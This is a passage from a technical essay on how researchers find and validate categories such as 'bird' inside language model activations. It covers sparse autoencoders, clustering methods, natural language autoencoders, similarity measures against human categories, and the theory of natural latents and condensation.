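Suppose a text about a robin has the activation b and a text about a penguin has the activation b + p, where b and p are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Park and colleagues found nested categories arranged this way. The natural dictionary has one latent for b and one for p. A penguin text activates both with strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

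If the second latent instead points along b + p, its unit-length direction is (b + p)/√2, and at a strength of √2 it reconstructs the penguin text by itself. The penalty on that text falls to 1.41λ, and the penalty on robin texts stays at λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every text perfectly, so training favors the second, which has the lower penalty.

For this to work, the "bird" latent must be inactive on penguins. Encoder weights of b − p achieve this because their dot product with the activation is 1 for a robin and 0 for a penguin. The texts that activate the latent most strongly will all be about birds, so it will look like a "bird" detector. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the model does not treat penguins as birds, even though the activation's dot product with b is 1 for both animals.

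In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption and proved that it lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another. They also trained a four-latent SAE on sums of four made-up features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

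The researchers then looked for absorption in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words as categories. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but it was inactive on the word "short", and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's cosine. But the "short" latent was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for S when naming the word's first letter. After the researchers took the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

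Splitting is a milder problem. If every bird in the texts is a songbird, a waterbird or a flightless bird, a small dictionary may have one latent for birds, while a larger one may have a latent for each kind and none for birds in general. Chanin and colleagues found that the letter L had split into one latent for lowercase words and one for uppercase words. They detected splits by training probes on one latent, then two, and so on, and looking for a jump in accuracy. Once a split is noticed, combining its latents can recover the category. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still appears to work.

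Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts words that a probe classifies correctly, but on which the main latents are inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer. The measure therefore requires a probe, which in turn requires labels. For an unlabelled category, one possible warning sign is a mismatch between a latent's encoder weights and its direction, which have a cosine of 0.71 in the penguin example. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such mismatches but note that the mismatches may have other causes.

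### Dictionaries that change from run to run

An SAE starts from random weights, so another training run gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much these dictionaries overlap. They trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosines were at least 0.7.

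For an SAE with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, 42 percent of the latents were shared between training runs, compared with only 30 percent for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the others. SAEs with the sparsity penalty described above were more stable than TopK SAEs. Some of the unshared latents had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single run can miss categories that another run would find.

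Even if a latent is missing from the second SAE, that SAE may still represent the same information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents appeared in either nearly all the other SAEs or almost none. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them, though these SAEs were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and the test compared only decoder directions. The unstable latents mostly respond to surface features such as word fragments, and removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

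The unstable latents nevertheless covered much the same subspace in every run. If the model represents something in several dimensions, such as the days of the week on a circle, two SAEs may divide the circle at different points. But the shared subspace was large, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, so its stability doesn't identify any particular category.

An SAE can still benefit from more training data when its reconstruction is already good. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the latents strictly matched those of the full SAE, compared with 29 percent at 50 million tokens.

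### Comparisons with plain probes and random dictionaries

If the dictionary contains the model's own categories, a classifier built from a few latents should need less data than one built from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding this SAE probe would help a researcher who already chose among five ordinary methods using validation data.

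With plenty of data, the SAE probe scored best on validation in 14 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test score. It gave no consistent benefit with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Plain logistic regression did better on average with mislabelled examples, and usually did better when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. These results are good evidence for using a plain probe when labels are available, but weaker evidence about searching for unlabelled categories, which a plain probe cannot do.

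A more direct test is to plant known features and see whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. As in real text, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore easily miss a rare category even when it reconstructs the activations well.

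Korznikov and colleagues used activations from real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with ones that had some weights fixed at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model's answers, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One version let each direction move during training but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with the direction of a real category, whereas unrelated directions have cosines near 0. But versions with completely fixed directions or encoder weights also remained competitive, so high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found the model's categories.

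In 2026, SAEs are therefore still useful for suggesting categories, but a dictionary is not a reliable list of what the model represents. A latent is a better candidate if it reappears when the SAE is trained with other seeds. Failing to find a latent for a category is only weak evidence that the model lacks the category, especially if the category is rare or has common subcategories.

### Clustering the activations directly

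A simpler approach treats a category as a clump of activations. The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until the assignments settle. It tries to minimize

Σ_t ‖h_t − c_{a(t)}‖²,

where a(t) is the cluster of activation h_t and c_{a(t)} is its centre. Unlike an SAE, which can describe a token with dozens of latents, k-means puts each token in exactly one cluster.

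K-means chooses clusters that minimize the average squared distance between each point and its cluster's center, so it is sensitive to whatever varies most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations lie at +5 or −5 along one axis depending on the text's language, and at +1 or −1 along another depending on whether the text is about birds or other animals. Dividing the texts by language lowers the average squared distance by 25, while separating birds from other animals lowers it by only 1. With two clusters, k-means will therefore separate the languages and mix birds with other animals, even though a linear probe could identify the birds perfectly.

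In an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, k-means grouped a million activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, which were then repeatedly split in two to give 2,048. Some of the first 64 contained place names, biomedical terms or nouns, and the nouns later separated into groups such as objects, spaces and concepts. But the preposition "in" had separate clusters for medical texts, the beginnings of sentences and positions after a verb. Since a cluster can be narrower than a single word, a category like "bird" could be scattered across many clusters.

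In the coherence test, a language model judge had to tell 20 snippets from one cluster apart from a decoy set, which had one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge identified the real set about 97 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent when the sets came from SAE latents. But the comparison favored the clusters. Each of the 64 large clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so its best 20 were the top 0.01 percent. An SAE latent had only about 39 candidates, so its best 20 included many on which it was barely active. The judge could also have recognized a real set by a repeated word.

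The experiment then replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with one in the direction of a cluster's centre, keeping the original distance from the overall average. After a prompt ending in "import java", the centre of a cluster of "org" tokens made the model continue with an "org" package. In another prompt, the centre of a cluster of full stops made it begin a new sentence in the middle of the old one. These examples show that a centre can stand in for a typical token of its cluster. They don't isolate a category, because the replacement overwrites everything else the activation contained. For "bird", a better test would change the activation only along the difference between two centres and then ask the model about eggs, nests and feathers.

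### Clusters of any shape

K-means also works badly if a category is long or curved, since its two ends may be farther from each other than from another category. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, adapted a method from image models that avoids this problem. First, the UMAP algorithm reduces the activations to 50 dimensions, keeping near neighbors together where possible. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, then searches for dense regions of any shape separated by sparser ones. Each token receives a degree of membership in each region, and tokens in sparse areas count as noise.

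Specht and colleagues applied the method to 100,000 tokens from each of nine models. In the median case, it placed only 45 percent of the tokens in a cluster. The share fell from about 65 percent in early layers to about 40 percent in later ones, where one would expect the more abstract categories. The median separation between clusters was 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.5 in image models. A cluster needed at least 50 tokens, so the method could not have found "penguin" if fewer than 50 of the sampled tokens concerned penguins.

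The clusters may not correspond to meanings either. A language model labelled the clusters from Qwen3-8B and described 53 percent as purely syntactic. Specht and colleagues also clustered English and Mandarin text together and checked whether translations of the same sentence fell into the same clusters. In Qwen3-4B, translated pairs shared 24.5 percent of their cluster membership, compared with 19.6 percent for mismatched pairs. The small difference suggests that most of the overlap came from something other than the sentence's meaning. GPT-2 showed almost no difference. Specht and colleagues used the clusters mainly to compare layers and models, and did not test whether the models use them.

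### Clustering by response to the training data

All of these methods group activations that look alike, but two similar activations may matter to the model in different ways. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, instead group tokens by which parts of the model their prediction depends on. They ask how each attention head would respond if a particular token y after a particular context x became slightly more common in the training data. For head C, this susceptibility is

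χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)].

The covariance is over many slightly altered copies of the model's weights w. φ_C measures something about head C, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss on all text. The susceptibility is large and positive if the alterations that raise φ_C tend to improve the prediction of this token more than the prediction of other tokens. Each token in context has a list of susceptibilities, one per head, and tokens with similar lists are probably predictable for similar reasons.

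Gordon and colleagues computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and linked each token to its nearest neighbors. They looked for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead out of it. If a group's tokens have 1,000 link ends in total and 100 of them belong to links that leave the group, its conductance is 0.1. A random group has a conductance near 1.

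The search produced 510 clusters. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that fitted over 90 percent of their tokens. The asterisk had separate clusters for multiplication and text formatting, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared one. Of all the clusters, 50.8 percent matched an SAE latent from the related model Pythia-70M, which suggests that both methods detect some of the same structure.

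Most of the clusters concern grammar, punctuation, code or mathematical notation. "Months and seasons" is one of the few that resemble a category of things in the world. There may be little else to find in a small model, but larger models did not give a richer list. Although the original clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, new searches in the larger models found only 241 to 358. Gordon and colleagues think susceptibilities may be harder to estimate in larger models, and that responses to many overlapping patterns may blur the clusters.

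### A search for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B

A model could also represent a category as one corner of a simplex whose interior represents uncertainty, like the belief states in small transformers. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for such simplices in Gemma-2-9B without deciding in advance what the corners should mean.

The search began with an SAE for layer 20 that has 16,384 latents. Levinson sorted the latents' directions into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that the directions in each group lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. For each group S, he computed its contribution to the activation at every token where at least one of its latents was active:

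x_t = Σ_{i∈S} z_{t,i} d_i,

where d_i is the direction of latent i and z_{t,i} is its strength. He then trained a small network, AANet, to describe each x_t as a mixture of K extreme cases. The mixture weights, called barycentric coordinates, give the token's position in a simplex with K corners. He tried two to seven corners and looked for the point at which another corner stopped improving the fit much. He left out shapes with two corners, because a line between two points is just an ordinary direction.

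In a small transformer trained on five independent hidden processes, the method found a separate group for each process. The groups explained between 31 and 89 percent of the variance in the correct belief states. In Gemma-2-9B, the method produced 13 candidates, 11 triangles and two tetrahedra, with 4 to 26 latents each. Levinson also divided the latents into random groups of the same sizes, and three of these passed the same screening.

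A triangle can appear even if the model represents no mixture. Three latents that each respond to a different kind of text will form a triangle, and each latent may already contain everything useful about its own kind. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the simplex predicts the next token better than the best single latent does. For each group, he took the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and fitted linear models to predict each log-probability, one from the simplex coordinates and one from each latent alone. He then tested the models on held-out samples. He ran this test separately on samples near the corners and on samples from the interior.

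Three groups passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two of them passed both tests, so five of the 13 passed at least one:

| Group | Latents | Suggested meaning of the corners | Tokens predicted better from position, near corners | The same, in the interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Content words, function words, specialized vocabulary | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
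| 512_229 | 22 | Simple, formal and complex syntax | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | Simple, third-person formal and instructional text | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | Function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | Third, first and second person | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |

According to the reported values, none of the three null groups passed either test, although a caption in the paper mentions one that did. Levinson treats the contrast between five real groups passing and no null groups passing as the central result, but it is weak with so few null groups. If random groups passed as often as the real ones did (5 in 13), all three would fail about 23 percent of the time.

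The test also favors the simplex because it compares a position in a triangle, which combines information from several latents, with a single latent. Two unrelated latents that each help predict the next token could together predict it better than either alone. A fairer test would compare the simplex with a prediction from all the group's latents at once. Levinson raises a similar doubt about 512_181, which has the most consistent advantage but no clear meaning, because its 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions.

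For the steering test, language models first described the corners and then judged whether new texts matched the descriptions. Eight of the 13 groups had at least two corners that the judge could recognize well enough. Levinson pushed the activations of these groups towards a chosen corner, and the judge decided whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. The eight groups scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the three null groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only 768_596 scored higher than the best null group. Each score is the best of nine combinations of steering strength and duration, which makes a high score by luck more likely.

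Group 768_596 is the only one that both tests support. But four of the five groups that passed the prediction test could not be tested by steering, because their corners were too unclear.

Even for 768_596, the evidence supports a line better than a triangle. The judge recognized the second-person corner in only 7 percent of unsteered samples, and 8,258 of the 10,536 samples near any corner were near that one, so it may be a default state with no specific meaning. Steering worked between the other two corners, with scores of 0.667 and 0.429. In the triangle's interior, where a mixture should matter most, position explained none of the variance in next-token probabilities, while the best single latent explained 9 percent. The model may well have a direction that distinguishes the first person from the third, which would not require a simplex.

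Levinson describes the results as preliminary and says that confirming them would take data sets in which the correct position of each text is known. The search also covered only one layer of one model, and it inherits the weaknesses of the SAE it started from. For example, if the SAE's latent for "bird" misses penguins, a simplex built from that latent will miss them too.

### Putting activations into words

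A recent method makes no assumption about geometry and asks a language model to describe the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study from Anthropic, trained two copies of the model under investigation. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average of

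‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where V(h) is the description and R turns it back into an activation. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by another model. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance at that stage and 60 to 80 percent after the full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, so the two copies had probably not developed a private code.

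The method can reveal a category that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

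The descriptions also contain many false statements, often plausible ones. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

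A true statement in a description can also mislead about whether an activation represents a category. The verbalizer is a copy of a language model, so it can draw on learned information that penguins are birds. If an activation contains only "penguin", the verbalizer may still write "a flightless bird". Deleting the word "bird" from the description would not show whether the activation contained that category, because the reconstructor has also learned about penguins and could fill the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that the verbalizer infers more than the activation contains.

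Editing the description gives a better test. The researchers changed the planned rhyme word in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts. They also replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. This second edit is more informative because "penalty" was not itself the answer. For "bird", one could change "bird" to "mammal" throughout a description of an invented animal and see whether the model stops predicting that the animal lays eggs.

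The method takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens of description for every activation it examines. On Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The method also doesn't provide a direction or boundary for a category, so a researcher who finds "bird" in the descriptions still needs a probe or an edited description to determine which animals the model includes in that category.

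### Assumptions and checks

| Method | Form it assumes | Typical failure | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction, with few active at once | The category splits, loses members to narrower latents, or disappears in another run | Train with other seeds, and test unusual members such as penguins |
| K-means | A compact clump, with one cluster per token | Clusters follow the word, the language or another strong difference | Hold the last word and the language fixed |
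| UMAP and HDBSCAN | A dense region of any shape | Many tokens count as noise, and rare categories vanish | Report the share of tokens in clusters, and repeat with other texts |
| Susceptibility clusters | Tokens whose predictions depend on the same parts of the model | Most clusters concern grammar and formatting | Measure the clusters' conductance in another model |
| Simplex search | A mixture of three or more pure cases | Unrelated latents happen to outline a triangle | Compare with all the group's latents together, and with many random groups |
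| Natural language autoencoder | Anything the verbalizer can express in words | Descriptions are plausible but false, or add what the verbalizer knows | Edit the description and test predictions that the edit does not name |

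## Checking the model's category against the world's

A category inside a model can be readable, stable and in use, and still differ from the one the researcher has in mind. A model's category for birds, for example, may include bats and leave out penguins, or it may have the right members while the model treats the wrong ones as typical. To check for such differences, researchers compare the model's grouping of a set of items with another grouping of the same set, usually one that people made.

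### Comparing memberships and similarities

Suppose people sort eight animals into four birds (robin, sparrow, eagle, penguin) and four mammals (mouse, dog, whale, bat). Suppose also that clustering a model's activations puts the robin, sparrow, eagle and bat in one group and the rest in another. The clusters match people's sorting for six of the eight animals, but this is weak evidence that the model has the same categories. Clusters have no labels, so either one may count as the birds, and 34 of the 70 ways to choose four animals for the first group match at least six animals.

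A useful score therefore has to subtract what chance would give. The mutual information I between the two groupings, which measures how much one tells us about the other, is 0.189 bits out of a possible 1. Random groupings with the same group sizes average 0.115 bits. The adjusted mutual information is

AMI = (I − I_chance) / (I_max − I_chance),

which gives 0.074/0.885, or 0.08. The normalized version, NMI, skips the correction and gives 0.19. Another common score, the adjusted Rand index, applies the same correction to the number of pairs that both groupings put together. There are 6 such pairs, against 5.14 expected by chance and a maximum of 12, so the index is 0.125. If there were 800 animals split in the same proportions, chance would contribute almost nothing and the AMI would be 0.19.

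The other approach ignores boundaries and compares similarities. For every pair of items, the researcher takes the model's similarity (for example, the cosine between two activations) and a human rating, and computes the correlation over all pairs:

r = corr(S_model(i, j), S_people(i, j)), for all i < j.

Here are invented values for four animals:

| Pair | People, from 0 to 10 | Model, cosine |
|---|---|---|
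| Robin and sparrow | 9 | 0.9 |
| Robin and penguin | 5 | 0.4 |
| Sparrow and penguin | 5 | 0.4 |
| Robin and bat | 3 | 0.6 |
| Sparrow and bat | 3 | 0.6 |
| Penguin and bat | 1 | 0.2 |

The correlation is 0.75, which most people would call strong. But in the model the bat is closer to the robin and the sparrow than the penguin is, so a boundary for "bird" drawn from these similarities would be wrong. Membership scores measure the boundary but not how the category is arranged inside it, so they are worth reporting alongside the correlation.

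### Human categories and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made both kinds of comparison for more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They digitized three classic psychology data sets from 1973, 1975 and 1978, which together contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. They then used k-means to group each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories.

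Agreement with the human categories was above chance for every model. The average AMI was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe, a similar method, came close to the best scores of modern models. Much of the agreement can therefore be learned from which words occur together, as Nava and Wyart found for the hierarchy in Gemma's vocabulary. In OLMo-7B, a model with public training checkpoints, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

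An AMI of 0.55 leaves plenty of disagreement between the model's groupings and the human categories, but the model may be right in some of those cases. According to Shani and colleagues, the 1973 ratings include the bat as an atypical bird. A model that correctly grouped bats with mammals would get a lower score for it.

To compare typicality in models and people, Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated that ranking with the human one. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models built to generate text. The layers that separated the categories best matched human typicality less closely than the input vectors did.

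This pattern makes some sense because membership and typicality are different quantities even in a mixture model. Take the earlier kinds A and B, where each property matches its kind with probability 0.9. An object is almost certainly A whether it has five A-like properties (posterior 0.99998) or four (0.999). But the probability of seeing exactly those properties on an A object is 0.59 with five and 0.07 with four. A layer that represented only the posterior would barely distinguish robins from penguins. The cosine with the category's name is also a rough measure of typicality, since it partly reflects how people use the word "bird". Distance from the average of the members might give a different result.

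Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. They scored a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance from an item to its cluster's centre),

where lower is better, and the models' clusters always beat the human categories. I find this part of the study hard to accept.

The distances are between the models' own vectors, and k-means forms clusters that make those distances small, so almost any other grouping of the same items would have larger distances.

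### Whether the world fixes the category

Human categories are only a stand-in for real-world categories. If nothing in the world determines which animals belong together, then calling the model's category wrong only means that it differs from ours.

One objection is that comparing the model's category with the world's can't settle whether the model represents the real category, because the comparison is circular. To find the cluster of dogs, we have to look at fur, barking and genomes rather than at distance from Paris or the number of letters in the owner's name, and we know which properties to look at because we already know what dogs are like. There is a second circle, because the typical properties of dogs depend on which animals count as dogs, which in turn depends on the typical properties.

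The second circle is harmless, because two quantities can define each other and still have definite values as long as the definitions aren't equivalent. For example, "a is half of b" and "b is two more than a" give a = 2 and b = 4, whereas "b is twice a" would only restate the first definition. Clustering works the same way. Suppose six animals score 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 on some property, and we want two groups in which every animal is closer to its own group's average than to the other's. Of the five places to cut the list, only the one between 3 and 10 works. Cutting after 10, for example, gives averages of 4 and 11.5, but the animal that scored 10 is closer to the second average. Larger data sets may have several solutions, but usually not many.

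The observer still chooses which properties to compare, and the best reply is that for some categories the choice hardly matters. Sorting animals by genome, skeleton, skin covering or call produces much the same group of birds each time. "Pet" fails this test, because you can't tell from a rabbit's genome whether it lives in a hutch or a field. If different properties produce the same group, that is a reasonable sign that the category depends more on the world than on the observer. But somebody has to list the properties to try, and endlessly many arbitrary ones would produce other groups. Some critics would start from use instead, and ask what knowing the category allows someone to do.

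Categories that people create pass the test surprisingly often. Lawyers could change which clusters exist by inventing a new type of contract, but they would have to write and enforce such contracts. Describing the existing contracts differently would not change the clusters.

### Natural latents

If the world does fix some categories, different learners should arrive at matching ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is certain to happen. They imagine two learners who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

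- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to recover Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Distant regions of the gas are independent given the temperature, and a thermometer in any region will show that temperature.

The theorem concerns any other latent Λ′ that also mediates between the two parts. If Λ is natural, Λ′ determines it, up to an error:

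H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is how far Λ′ falls short of mediation and ε_red is how far Λ falls short of redundancy, both in bits. The reasoning is short. Both parts contain Λ, so Λ is something they share. Λ′ accounts for everything they share, so Λ′ must contain Λ. Naturalness is also necessary for such a guarantee. The second learner could simply use X₁ itself as a latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, and then Λ has to be recoverable from X₁.

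In their worked case, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. All biases are equally likely beforehand. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant, because either batch usually shows it. The exceptions are the roughly 6 percent of coins within about 0.03 of fair, for which the other batch's majority is almost equally likely to be heads or tails. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

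For kinds A and B, the label mediates exactly, because the properties are independent given the kind. But a single property leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the label isn't natural over single properties. If we divide ten properties into two groups of five, each group leaves only 0.043 bits on average. Any other variable that explains the connection between the groups must then determine the label to within 0.09 bits. With enough properties in each group, any explanation of why the properties go together must contain the information "A or B" somewhere.

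Grouping also matters for flips of a biased coin. Three flips have no useful natural latent, since one flip gives little information about the bias, but two batches of 500 flips have one. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that the latent can still be determined after any one part is removed, as the color of a bicycle in a photograph can be after a pixel is removed. That version covers more cases but gives a weaker guarantee.

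"Bird" could be natural at two levels. The first is a latent over a single animal's properties, which is whether that animal is a bird. The second is a latent over large samples of birds, which is what birds are generally like, since any thousand birds give roughly the same picture. The second level would explain how two people who have never seen the same bird can use the word in the same way.

### What the theorem leaves open

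The theorem guarantees only that the model has the information that determines the category. A model that stored the first half of a text word for word, and computed nothing from it, would have a mediator and so would "determine" the category in the theorem's sense. As with the probes discussed earlier, this is the weak claim that the text itself carries the information. The theorem doesn't establish that a simple readout can find the category or that the model has a separate variable for it. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited room to favor natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem.

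The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The learners must make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. A language model predicts text, and its parts are passages. If a zoologist's parts are wings and skeletons, the theorem doesn't apply to the zoologist and the model.

There may also be too many natural latents. White birds have things in common beyond being birds, and so do one-legged white birds. No learner can store a latent for every such collection, and the theory doesn't predict which ones a learner will choose.

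The most serious gap concerns information that is present only in the whole. Let X₁ and X₂ be two fair coins, and let Λ be whether they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about Λ, but the two together determine it. Many ordinary categories are somewhat like this. No single atom of a dog shows that it belongs to a dog, and an exchange of letters may form a contract although neither the offer nor the acceptance would be one alone. The test could instead require that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the parts be enough to determine the category. But one can build artificial codes in which any 2 percent of the parts reveal everything and any smaller share reveals nothing, and these would pass the test without behaving like a natural category. Such codes need enormous parts, so limiting the size of the parts might exclude them, but nobody has yet made this work.

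### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with many latent variables at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) introduces it with the example of a diary of birds' visits to a feeder. If the diary were stored in the shortest possible code, a reader might have to unpack all of it to look up a single visit. Condensation instead favors an arrangement in which answering each question takes little reading. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* calls this property local relevance.

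Demski imagines a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Anyone who asks several questions at once has to fetch every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The total length of those notebooks can never be less than the entropy of the answers.

Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a bird or a mammal, and three sentences each mention one of four equally likely facts about its kind. No fact applies to both kinds, so each sentence contains 3 bits of information, one for the kind and two for the choice of fact.

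| Arrangement | Cost of one sentence | Two sentences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notebook for each sentence | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| One notebook for everything | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The kind in a shared notebook, the facts in separate ones | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum for every question, by giving "bird or mammal" its own notebook. In Eisenstat's terms, it is a perfect condensation.

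His main theorem says that two good condensations of the same data must roughly correspond. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that, in the perfect case, each latent in one model is a function of the matching latent in the other and everything above it in the hierarchy. They show that the agreement of natural latents is a special case of this. They also give an example with 36 points from four clusters arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the whole sequence but badly on most small subsets, while a model with variables for the groups and clusters does much better on the subsets. Language models are trained to predict each token from the earlier ones, so low prediction error does not guarantee that their internal representations are well organized.

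The theory has limits. According to Demski, some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately, and the theory ignores the cost of computation. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat wants better examples to show where his theorem applies, since his simplest one involves sums of dice. He also describes cases in which two good models match only loosely, with each variable in one determined by a few in the other. This resembles what happens when a sparse autoencoder splits "bird" into songbirds and waterbirds.

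An informal experiment applied the cost measure to features from GPT-2. Sparse autoencoder latents did better than the main directions of variation on the openings of children's stories. They did worse when the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, because each latent tended to cover a single word. The experiment didn't test the theorem's prediction that two good sets of features agree.

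### Whether models converge

Comparing trained models is a more direct way to look for shared categories. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a common picture of reality, whether they learn from text or from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Other work from 2026 casts doubt on much of that evidence.

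One problem is that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' full tables of similarities between items, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA rises with the models' width even when their activations are unrelated. For purely random vectors with d dimensions and n items, it is about d/(n + d), so two models with 4,096 dimensions compared on 1,000 items would score about 0.80 by chance. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

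The remedy is to shuffle the items in one model, so that "robin" in the first model lines up with "toaster" in the second, and recompute the score, repeating this many times. If the researcher reports the score for the best pair of layers, each shuffle must also use its best pair. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in whole-table measures disappeared, but agreement about which items are near each other remained. The same shuffle would also suit a comparison between a model and human ratings of animals.

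*Convergence Without Understanding* has a result that fits this.

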